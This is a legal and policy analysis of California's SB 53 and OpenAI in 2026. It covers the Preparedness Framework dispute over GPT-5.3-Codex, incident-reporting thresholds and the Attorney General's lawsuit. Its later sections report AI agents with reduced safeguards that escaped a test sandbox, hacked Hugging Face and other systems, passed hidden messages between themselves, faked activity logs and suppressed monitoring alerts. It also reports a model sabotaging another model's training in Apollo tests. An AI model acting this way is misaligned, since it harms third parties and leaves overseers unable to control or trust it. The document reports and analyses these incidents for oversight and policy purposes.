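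Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that out, which he praised, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly. His phrase "High capability in autonomy" was slightly inaccurate, because the framework sets no High level for autonomy. It lists long-range autonomy only as a "research category", which OpenAI had promised to study further. Ten months after that promise, OpenAI still had no proper test for long-range autonomy, although its reading of the framework now depended on one.

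OpenAI also argued that it had no evidence the model was inclined to misbehave in the relevant ways. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behavior. But it found that GPT-5.3-Codex, when instructed to sabotage another model's training, did so better than human experts and any model Apollo had tested before. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on what the model couldn't do, and Apollo cautioned that these gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments of that kind.

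### The duties OpenAI may have breached

In a legal case, the Attorney General would presumably treat the Preparedness Framework as the document that bound OpenAI in February. If OpenAI denied that this was its SB 53 framework, it would have to name another document that met the law's requirements. Without one, it would have been violating the duty to publish a framework since January 1. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", which suggests it believed it had a valid framework.

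OpenAI apparently relied on its old policy unchanged, which supports claim (a), that the frameworks would restate existing policies. OpenAI wrote that policy before the Legislature passed the law, when it had no reason to expect a prosecutor to read it.

The Attorney General could most simply argue that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework. He would have to show that the framework required the safeguards, that OpenAI used the model in-house on a large scale, and that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's system card contains much of the evidence for the last two points.

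Good faith would not be a complete defense. The law's good-faith exception, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies only to statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework and fails to follow it is still liable, although a court might well impose a smaller penalty for an honest mistake.

The outcome would then depend on how a court reads an unclear framework, and SB 53 gives no guidance on that. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project's reading. But when the state seeks a penalty, courts tend to expect the defendant to have had fair warning of what was forbidden, which would favor OpenAI. A framework is neither a contract nor a statute, so a court could take either approach.

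If ambiguity excuses a company, companies will have even more reason to write vague frameworks. If courts read ambiguity against the company, lawyers will want clearer frameworks, but they can get them by removing promises as well as by making them more precise.

A case based on misleading statements would be weaker. In the system card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High was "activating the associated safeguards". If those included the misalignment safeguards, that sentence was wrong. But OpenAI disclosed in the section on internal deployment that it considered the misalignment safeguards unnecessary and that its monitoring had gaps. The spokesperson's statement about compliance might also be false if a court accepts the Midas Project's reading. The exception would apply to that statement if OpenAI believed it and the belief was reasonable. Calvin, who claims the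 wording was never ambiguous, is in effect arguing that the belief was unreasonable.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had violated the law, but he was uneasy about whom the law would punish. OpenAI was in trouble for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A company with a vaguer policy and a less candid system card would have given its critics nothing to quote. The required transparency reports only slightly reduce this problem, because companies choose how much detail to include.

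### Whether rewriting the framework could cure a breach

Nothing in SB 53 lets a company undo a violation by changing its framework afterward. A new version can change what the company must do from then on, but if OpenAI had already used the model in-house without the required safeguards, that would remain a violation. The law gives companies no period to correct a mistake before the state can seek a penalty.

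If the framework always meant what OpenAI later said it meant, there was no breach, and the note in the system card only explained it. If the framework meant what the Midas Project said, the note either changed nothing or was an attempt to change the requirement. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, by March 7. A note in a system card is not a modified framework, and OpenAI wrote that it would make its meaning explicit only in "future versions".

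The safeguards were still in the policy that summer. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) listed protection against a deceptive model during heavy internal use among the measures that a High rating is supposed to trigger. OpenAI had published its separate compliance framework in May, but that could not settle what the older policy had required in February.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute, which is awkward for supporters of the law. It had noticed the ambiguity before the release. It could have added six words about autonomy to the framework, published the new version with a sentence of justification, and used the model exactly as it did. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his summary, a company only has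 to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and neither violate it nor lie about it.

The case gives only qualified support to claim (e), that breaking a promise will have consequences. OpenAI had to defend itself publicly against an accusation of illegality, which it would not have faced under a voluntary policy. Mowshowitz thought the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to communicate than an argument about the wording of a corporate policy. But a company faces these consequences more for being careless about the text than for using a model without safeguards.

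### The Attorney General's reply and the possible fine

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI safety. It would not confirm or deny any potential or ongoing investigation. That is a normal answer for a prosecutor, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the office was investigating or had decided to do nothing. In her July article, Nolan still described the matter as an accusation that OpenAI disputed, and she reported no finding or fine.

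An Attorney General might have ordinary reasons not to want this as his first case. The central text is arguably ambiguous, the missing safeguards led to no known harm, and the dispute about autonomy would require technical experts on both sides. If he lost, other companies could cite the judgment whenever their own frameworks were unclear.

Nolan wrote that the fines could run into millions of dollars. That would require a court to find several violations, for instance by counting the failure to follow the framework separately from a misleading statement, or by counting each model. Counting by model soon mattered in practice, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. If the Midas Project is right about the framework, large-scale internal use of that model without adequate misalignment safeguards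 could be a second violation.

Even a fine of several million dollars would probably not have changed OpenAI's plans. Mowshowitz wrote that he would rather not pay such a fine, but that he would not delay the release by even a day if the fine were the only concern. This is one commentator's guess, though it agrees with the simple arithmetic for claim (c), that the penalties are too small or too unlikely to matter. OpenAI did not visibly retreat. On February 9, the day before Nolan's first article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was becoming available in three popular programming tools. That is weak evidence by itself, because the disputed safeguards concern internal use. A better test would be whether OpenAI added those safeguards in response to the complaint. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was accelerating work on them, but that was before the accusation.

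### Later complaints

In his February post, Mowshowitz also complained that Google had released Gemini 3 Deep Think V2 with "zero safety discussions whatsoever", but he did not accuse Google of violating SB 53. The law requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, so such a release could be a violation only if the product was one of these. A company might argue that it had only let an existing model run longer before answering.

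The dispute over autonomy returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Johnston reminded Nolan that OpenAI had rejected his group's warning in February by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The newer models had reportedly operated on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now?" he asked. Different and more capable models carried out the intrusion, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But even under its own reading of the framework, OpenAI could no longer argue that the newer models lacked autonomy.

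Several experts told Nolan that OpenAI might also have crossed a more serious threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the model involved looked "awfully like" a Critical one and asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

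Johnston agreed that a plain reading put it over the threshold but acknowledged the wording was open to argument. One of the two tests requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face qualified. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about it but promised a technical report after its review.

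As Nolan reported it, the accusation was that OpenAI had broken its own policy, not SB 53. She described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, though in February she had reported that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding. Between the two reports, OpenAI had published a separate compliance framework. If the promise to halt development remained only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could have broken its strictest commitment on cybersecurity without being liable for a penalty under SB 53.

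## Incident reporting and the agent intrusions of 2026

Cal OES receives reports under SB 53 through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which coordinates the state's defenses against cyberattacks. By August 2026 the center had opened a secure online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, described the portal to two Assembly committees on August 10, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

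A report can be very short. The statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company's internal use of a model was involved. A developer therefore has to explain why its own incident meets the definition, and one that reads the definition narrowly may not report it at all.

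More than seven months after the law took effect, it was not publicly known whether anyone had filed an incident report. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He did not answer directly, saying that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information about their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold". He also told the committees that Cal OES "can receive" internal-use risk summaries every quarter, but not whether it had received one. The reports are confidential, which may explain his caution, though disclosing only the total would have been unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

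The first official figures should come in Cal OES's annual report, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on January 1, 2027. The report will anonymize and aggregate incidents, so if there has been only one, readers may learn little more than that it happened. If the number is zero, they won't know whether nothing reportable occurred or a company failed to report an incident.

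At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This was too strong for the law's publication requirements, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks by then. Her doubt about confidential reporting was fair, because even as chair of the responsible committee she apparently knew no more than the public about whether developers were complying. Snow said that Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and was still writing its procedures for responding to reports.

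### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The committees had already scheduled the hearing when OpenAI announced on July 21 that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The news came to dominate the hearing. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using software tools and deciding each step as it goes.

OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. The committees' background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), quotes a Politico article reporting 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Two models took part, one on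 the market and one unreleased. They also reached accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes the findings of an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but they had discovered a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

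John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that the company had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its customers' data, or that the agents had broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. He attributed the incident to three conditions that he said were not typical of how OpenAI deploys its models: the improvised channel between agents, a highly persistent model that OpenAI used only internally, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

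Snow was more alarmed. He said that, unlike in the incidents he usually briefed legislators on, "there was no attacker", and that the harm reached businesses that did not know a test was under way. He also said that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack and that the problem had not been fixed in time.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its test logs, where it found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the models had not escaped. An outside company running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake, and the organizations had names very similar to those of the tests' fictional targets. Meta disclosed a similar incident within days of OpenAI's announcement. In September, Mission Local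 cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Snow's answer to Bauer-Kahan can be checked against the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face case | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No known theft of a frontier model's weights and no known injury | No |
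| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | A cyberattack without human direction, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Probably a loss of control, but no known injury | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Faked activity logs and hidden messages | Arguable |

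Apart from its scale, the intrusion came close to meeting the definition of a catastrophic risk. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. Either would be enough if the damage were large. But even if Hugging Face had spent $10 million on cleaning up, which would be a lot for a company of its size, the damage would have been only 1% of the $1 billion threshold.

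Most people would probably expect the loss-of-control category to apply, but in August OpenAI did not concede that it did. Lindsay said that the term had both technical and legal meanings, and that the relevant questions included whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were pursuing their objective, which was to pass a test, by means nobody had approved. The state could show a loss of control without winning this argument, but even winning it would not establish a duty to report, which arises only if someone dies or is injured. According to the complaint in California's later lawsuit, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). Those cases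 were reportable as losses of control only if someone was hurt.

Bauer-Kahan slightly misdescribed this part of the law at the hearing. She thought a loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but a single injury is enough. Her conclusion that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state learns does not depend on the mistake.

Guru said that one of the models involved in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model. If she meant that it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required a report about it even if it had injured someone, because all four kinds of reportable incident involve a frontier model. She suggested that legislators consider whether the threshold was still right, now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

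### The deception category

The deception category requires no injury or damage, but some descriptions of the law omit it. The California State Assembly's background paper describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), lists three kinds of incident and leaves out deception, though The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) includes it. Neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception in their exchange about the threshold, so Snow may have been thinking only of injuries and damage.

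The faked logs are the best reason to think that the category applies, because a developer relies on activity logs to know what its agents have done. The hidden messages also helped agents get around the separation that OpenAI had set up between them. The statute makes no exception for deception that serves some other goal. OpenAI might argue that the agents were cheating on a test and not trying to escape supervision, but they were still subverting the monitoring if they falsified the logs to hide the cheating.

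SB 53's evaluation exclusion covers a model's deceptive behavior only when the evaluation was designed to elicit it. Safety researchers often run such tests, for example by giving a model a reason to lie and seeing whether it does, and it would make little sense to report every lie they provoke. OpenAI's test was designed to find out whether models could discover and exploit software flaws, not to elicit deception. Mission Local summarized the law as covering incidents that "happen outside of an evaluation", a broader exclusion that would leave out most of what the agents did, because they were being evaluated at the time.

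OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to make models defeat security controls, so the agents did what it wanted. That argument is reasonable for attacks on the test's intended targets, but much weaker for attacks on OpenAI's own logs, which nobody had asked the agents to attack.

The final condition, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to satisfy, and there are good arguments that it didn't. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. According to Politico, Hugging Face found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though much more slowly. Stealing test answers is also much less serious than attacking a power grid.

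On the other side, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test, and some of them falsified the records of what they were doing. Agents that can do this might also attack a hospital. Lindsay himself called the incident a real-world example of how AI now lets attackers "conduct end to end attacks completely autonomously". The Legislature required a demonstration of increased risk, not of harm, so the modest damage does not settle the matter. But it did not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. The increase was large compared with what experts believed in 2024, but it may have been small compared with what OpenAI already knew about its models in June 2026.

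Cal OES was therefore right about three of the four kinds of incident. Its position on deception is defensible but far from obvious, and neither Snow's answer nor the agency's later statement to Mission Local, as published, explains it. METR published its findings about the logs in late August, after Snow testified, and Cal OES was still defending its position in September.

OpenAI may have missed the reporting deadline. If the 15-day reporting period started no later than the public announcement on July 21, OpenAI had until August 5 at the latest. On August 10, Lindsay told the committees that he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident because the investigation was unfinished. If the deception category applied, OpenAI was already late by then, unless it had filed a confidential report.

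A second possible case of reportable deception came up in early October, when OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the lawsuit as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These agents were in use, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not help OpenAI. OpenAI could still dispute whether suppressing alerts or disabling monitoring is a "deceptive technique", and whether it demonstrated enough additional risk. Cal OES might have a report about these agents, but the public would not know before January.

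Claim (b), that the duty to report would almost never apply, has held up well so far. At least six incidents became public within a few months: the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's three cases, Meta's, and the German website. None is publicly known to have triggered a report, and for most, deception seems to be the only ground that could have required one.

### How the facts came out

Almost everything known about the intrusions in August came from the companies. Snow acknowledged to the committees at the hearing that the information came from "voluntary public disclosure" and not from a legal obligation. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' own accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

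She was probably right. If the Hugging Face case had been reportable, OpenAI could have complied by giving Cal OES a date, a legal reason, a plain description of the event and an answer to the question about internal use. The public would have seen none of it. A mandatory report would still have helped, because OpenAI couldn't have chosen whether the state found out. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face had detected itself and could have made public anyway, but not the German website case. Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

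OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. The security company CrowdStrike helped it respond to the intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied how the agents had behaved. Lindsay told the committees, "We're not here to mark our own homework." METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. Without those findings, the public might not have learned about the message board or the faked logs.

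But OpenAI set limits on what METR and Redwood could examine. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI admitted that it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate:

- how well the company's safeguards against such an incident had worked;
- how far its security had failed;
- how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

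These questions matter most under SB 53. To show that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, the Attorney General would have to know which safeguards the company had, what it had learned by May and June, and what it did about the warnings. METR and Redwood could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the researchers had done a good job with what they were given. He said it was still unclear "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it", and that the company seemed to have carried on as usual despite the warning signs.

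A company can have ordinary reasons to limit an inquiry like this. A narrow inquiry is faster, and OpenAI's lawyers would have expected lawsuits. The limits are also public, so readers can take them into account. But an investigator invited by a company has to accept its terms, and SB 53 gives no outside investigator the right to insist on better ones.

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local, and more than 50 public interest groups urged Congress to investigate, according to Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In November 2025, ARI had predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. In 2026, the press uncovered the attack on the German website, and the Attorney General's lawsuit made public the figure of more than 80 losses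 of control. The channel the Legislature created for reporting serious incidents is not known to have contributed anything.

### Cal OES's defense of the threshold

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general principle, because criminals constantly attack large technology companies, and an office that received a report about every stolen password could easily overlook an important one. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to sort information about AI incidents among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

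The principle does not fit the case very well, though, because an AI company's own models carried out the attack at Hugging Face. Snow had drawn this distinction a month earlier, when he told the committees that these events differed from the cyber threats he usually described to them. A rule limited to such cases would not have overwhelmed Cal OES, since the known incidents of the summer would have produced a handful of reports. A state agency could have handled even the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI counted in its testing, and many of them would presumably have been too minor to report.

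The spokesperson could have cited better evidence of the Legislature's intent. In the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, legislators wrote that incident reporting enables monitoring of the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. They seem to have been thinking mainly of products that fail after customers start using them, whereas the 2026 incidents involved models under test. But they also required the reporting form to include a question about internal use, so they can't have meant to exclude everything that happens before release.

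Newsom's office offered a different defense, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Snow said much the same to Bauer-Kahan, promising to work with the Legislature if the thresholds needed to change. This is close to admitting that the definition was too narrow, and on September 18 the governor ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen it.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the case

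Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have applied to the intrusion because the bill had several different triggers.

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours even if no one had been hurt, and two of its triggers closely match the Hugging Face case: a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. To enforce this requirement, the state would not have had to prove deception, and the bill did not need to distinguish between kinds of evaluation.

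Wiener's old bill would have made a report much more likely, but OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in at Hugging Face did not demonstrably increase the risk of "critical harm", a term the bill reserved for large disasters. That argument would have been much like the dispute over "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53.

Preventing the intrusion is another matter. Calvin told Mission Local that under SB 1047 California could have started to set up mandatory audits and would have obliged companies to do more against losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years". These are plausible guesses, but the best-known parts of SB 1047 would not obviously have helped:

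- The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down. Lindsay said that OpenAI stopped the tests once it discovered what was happening, so it evidently could. It just didn't find out in time.
- The bill required yearly outside audits from 2026. An auditor might have noticed weaknesses in the test environment, or might have visited in the wrong month.
- A report 72 hours after the attack would have come too late for Hugging Face.

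Early reporting might have done more, because OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. If SB 1047 had obliged it to tell the state then, someone outside the company could have asked whether it was safe to continue the tests. But OpenAI would have had to judge in May that the activity had demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, and it kept testing, which suggests it would not have. The state would also have needed an office that knew which questions to ask.

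Wiener had an interest in the answer because he was running for Congress and AI safety was one of his main issues. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom to call the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna thought that the federal government should regulate the training methods he blamed for the incident. The concerns now look less hypothetical, but a person can accept that the risk was real and still think that a state law was the wrong way to deal with it.

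### Whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower protections could have filled some of these gaps. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who thought the company was required to report the faked logs and had failed to do so could have told the Attorney General and been protected from retaliation. Nobody is publicly known to have done this. The accounts by Mission Local, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK draw on the companies, outside investigators, reporters and the state's complaint, and none credits a disclosure under SB 53.

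AI workers spoke out in 2026, but mostly outside SB 53's reporting channels. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* recounts that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that the technology could "kill all humans". SB 53 does not protect statements to the press or the public, so neither the letter nor the warning counts as a use of the law.

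This neither confirms nor refutes claim (d), that the protections are too narrow to bring out important facts. The Attorney General may have received tips that he has kept confidential, and some could have helped his investigation of OpenAI.

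## The Attorney General's investigation, subpoena and lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents in which its agents had acted without authorization. This was the most serious step California had publicly taken against a frontier developer since SB 53 took effect. But Bonta based the case on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

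### From hiring plans to a subpoena

Bonta started preparing to enforce the state's new AI laws in 2025. That November, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help. A lawyer who suspects that a company skipped a promised test needs someone who can read the test logs.

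Attorney General Bonta's first public AI action of 2026 concerned sexual imagery, not catastrophic risk. On January 16, days after opening an investigation into images made with xAI's model Grok, he ordered the company to stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. In the announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he relied on criminal law and on civil laws other than SB 53. SB 53 had been in force for two weeks, but it doesn't cover harms of this kind.

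Bonta's office had also made an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 that let the company finish restructuring as a for-profit business. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit that agreement (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition argued that evidence from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed the company was abandoning its charitable mission.

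After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI. On September 30 he served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. He said the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the Hugging Face incident and the company's response to it.

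States without SB 53 were asking similar questions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania was joining a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the same intrusion. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described California as the latest to subpoena the company. SB 53 therefore doesn't seem to have helped Bonta act much earlier than other attorneys general. State attorneys general could already investigate businesses before 2026, and Bonta used those same powers.

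### What Bonta alleges

The California Attorney General's Office titled its 31-page complaint *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 unidentified "Does" so that the state can add parties later.

Bonta's central allegation is that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could find unknown flaws in computer networks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. It nevertheless removed their safeguards for testing and put them in an environment they could escape from. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it,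 days later.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its sandboxes as secure when, in his view, neither was. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article on the environmental news site Headwaters Wire, summarizes the complaint. According to that summary, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, which matters for SB 53.

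The attack on Hugging Face is one of several cases in the complaint. Bonta also cites intrusions into software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information. IBTimes UK reports that the foreign government was Australia's and that the agents reached non-public data there in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Bonta also says agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

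OpenAI reported the more than 80 losses of control to the Attorney General's office, and they were not necessarily all cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number was still higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Bonta says he got little else from the company. He complains that it answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", some already public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. He also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If he is right about the subpoenas, the company's response helps explain why he sued only 47 days after serving the September 30 subpoena. In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, and the judge can punish a party that refuses.

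Headwaters Wire also reports, citing the complaint, that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for less than a week, from September 25 to October 1. The pause ended the day after the subpoena. It may have been long enough to fix a specific flaw, but it seems less likely to have fixed the deeper problem Bonta alleges, a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

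### The remedies and OpenAI's answer

The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change how it works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that this would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also asks for:

- abatement of the public nuisance, which means removing the danger;
- restoration of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition;
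- disgorgement, or giving up profits from the alleged misconduct;
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

KPBS uses the term "monetary damages" loosely. Damages compensate a victim for a loss, and they don't appear in the complaint's title.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 hacking actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million, or about 19 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI, since it could slow the development of every later model.

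Responding publicly for OpenAI, Pusateri complained that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI companies had found. In his statement to the Associated Press, he said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He did not address the allegation that OpenAI had misled the public.

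He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions too. This is a fair complaint about Bonta's priorities but a weak legal defense, because a company can't normally excuse an unlawful practice by showing that its competitors do the same. It could still help OpenAI, because if careful companies using the best available methods also lose control of their agents, it is harder to argue that OpenAI's failures were foreseeable and unreasonable.

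Everything Bonta says about OpenAI's conduct remains an allegation. IBTimes UK noted after the filing that no court had ruled on whether the company had violated California law or created a public nuisance.

### Whether the state relies on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, which is in a different part of the Business and Professions Code, and none of the news accounts of the case mentions SB 53 as a basis for the suit. The title page doesn't list the 2025 restructuring agreement as a ground either. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Bonta's office as saying that OpenAI broke state laws through deficient safety procedures, the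 known testing of a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements.

SB 53 could still play an indirect part. The Unfair Competition Law separately bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs "borrow" a violation of almost any other law to show that a practice is unlawful. Bonta could therefore argue that OpenAI engaged in an unlawful business practice by violating SB 53, for example by departing from its own framework. According to IBTimes UK, the state objects to misleading statements and to unauthorized access to other people's systems. The second objection fits computer hacking laws more naturally than SB 53.

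So the only safe conclusion is that Bonta did not make SB 53 the main basis of the case. He didn't explain why, but comparing the three laws suggests some reasons.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | Breach of one of the law's own duties | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a considerable number of people |
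| Link to catastrophic risk | Needed for most duties | Not needed | Not needed |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | No fixed penalty |
| Orders to change conduct | Not in the penalty section | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, except in whistleblower cases | Attorney General, some other public lawyers, and private parties who lost money or property | Public officials, and private parties in some cases |

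The older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change its testing, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. If Bonta wanted to prevent another intrusion, he needed a law other than SB 53. He could have added an SB 53 claim and sought both fines and a court order, since SB 53 leaves other laws' remedies in place. But that would have given OpenAI another set of definitions to dispute, and SB 53's definitions are difficult for the state in this case.

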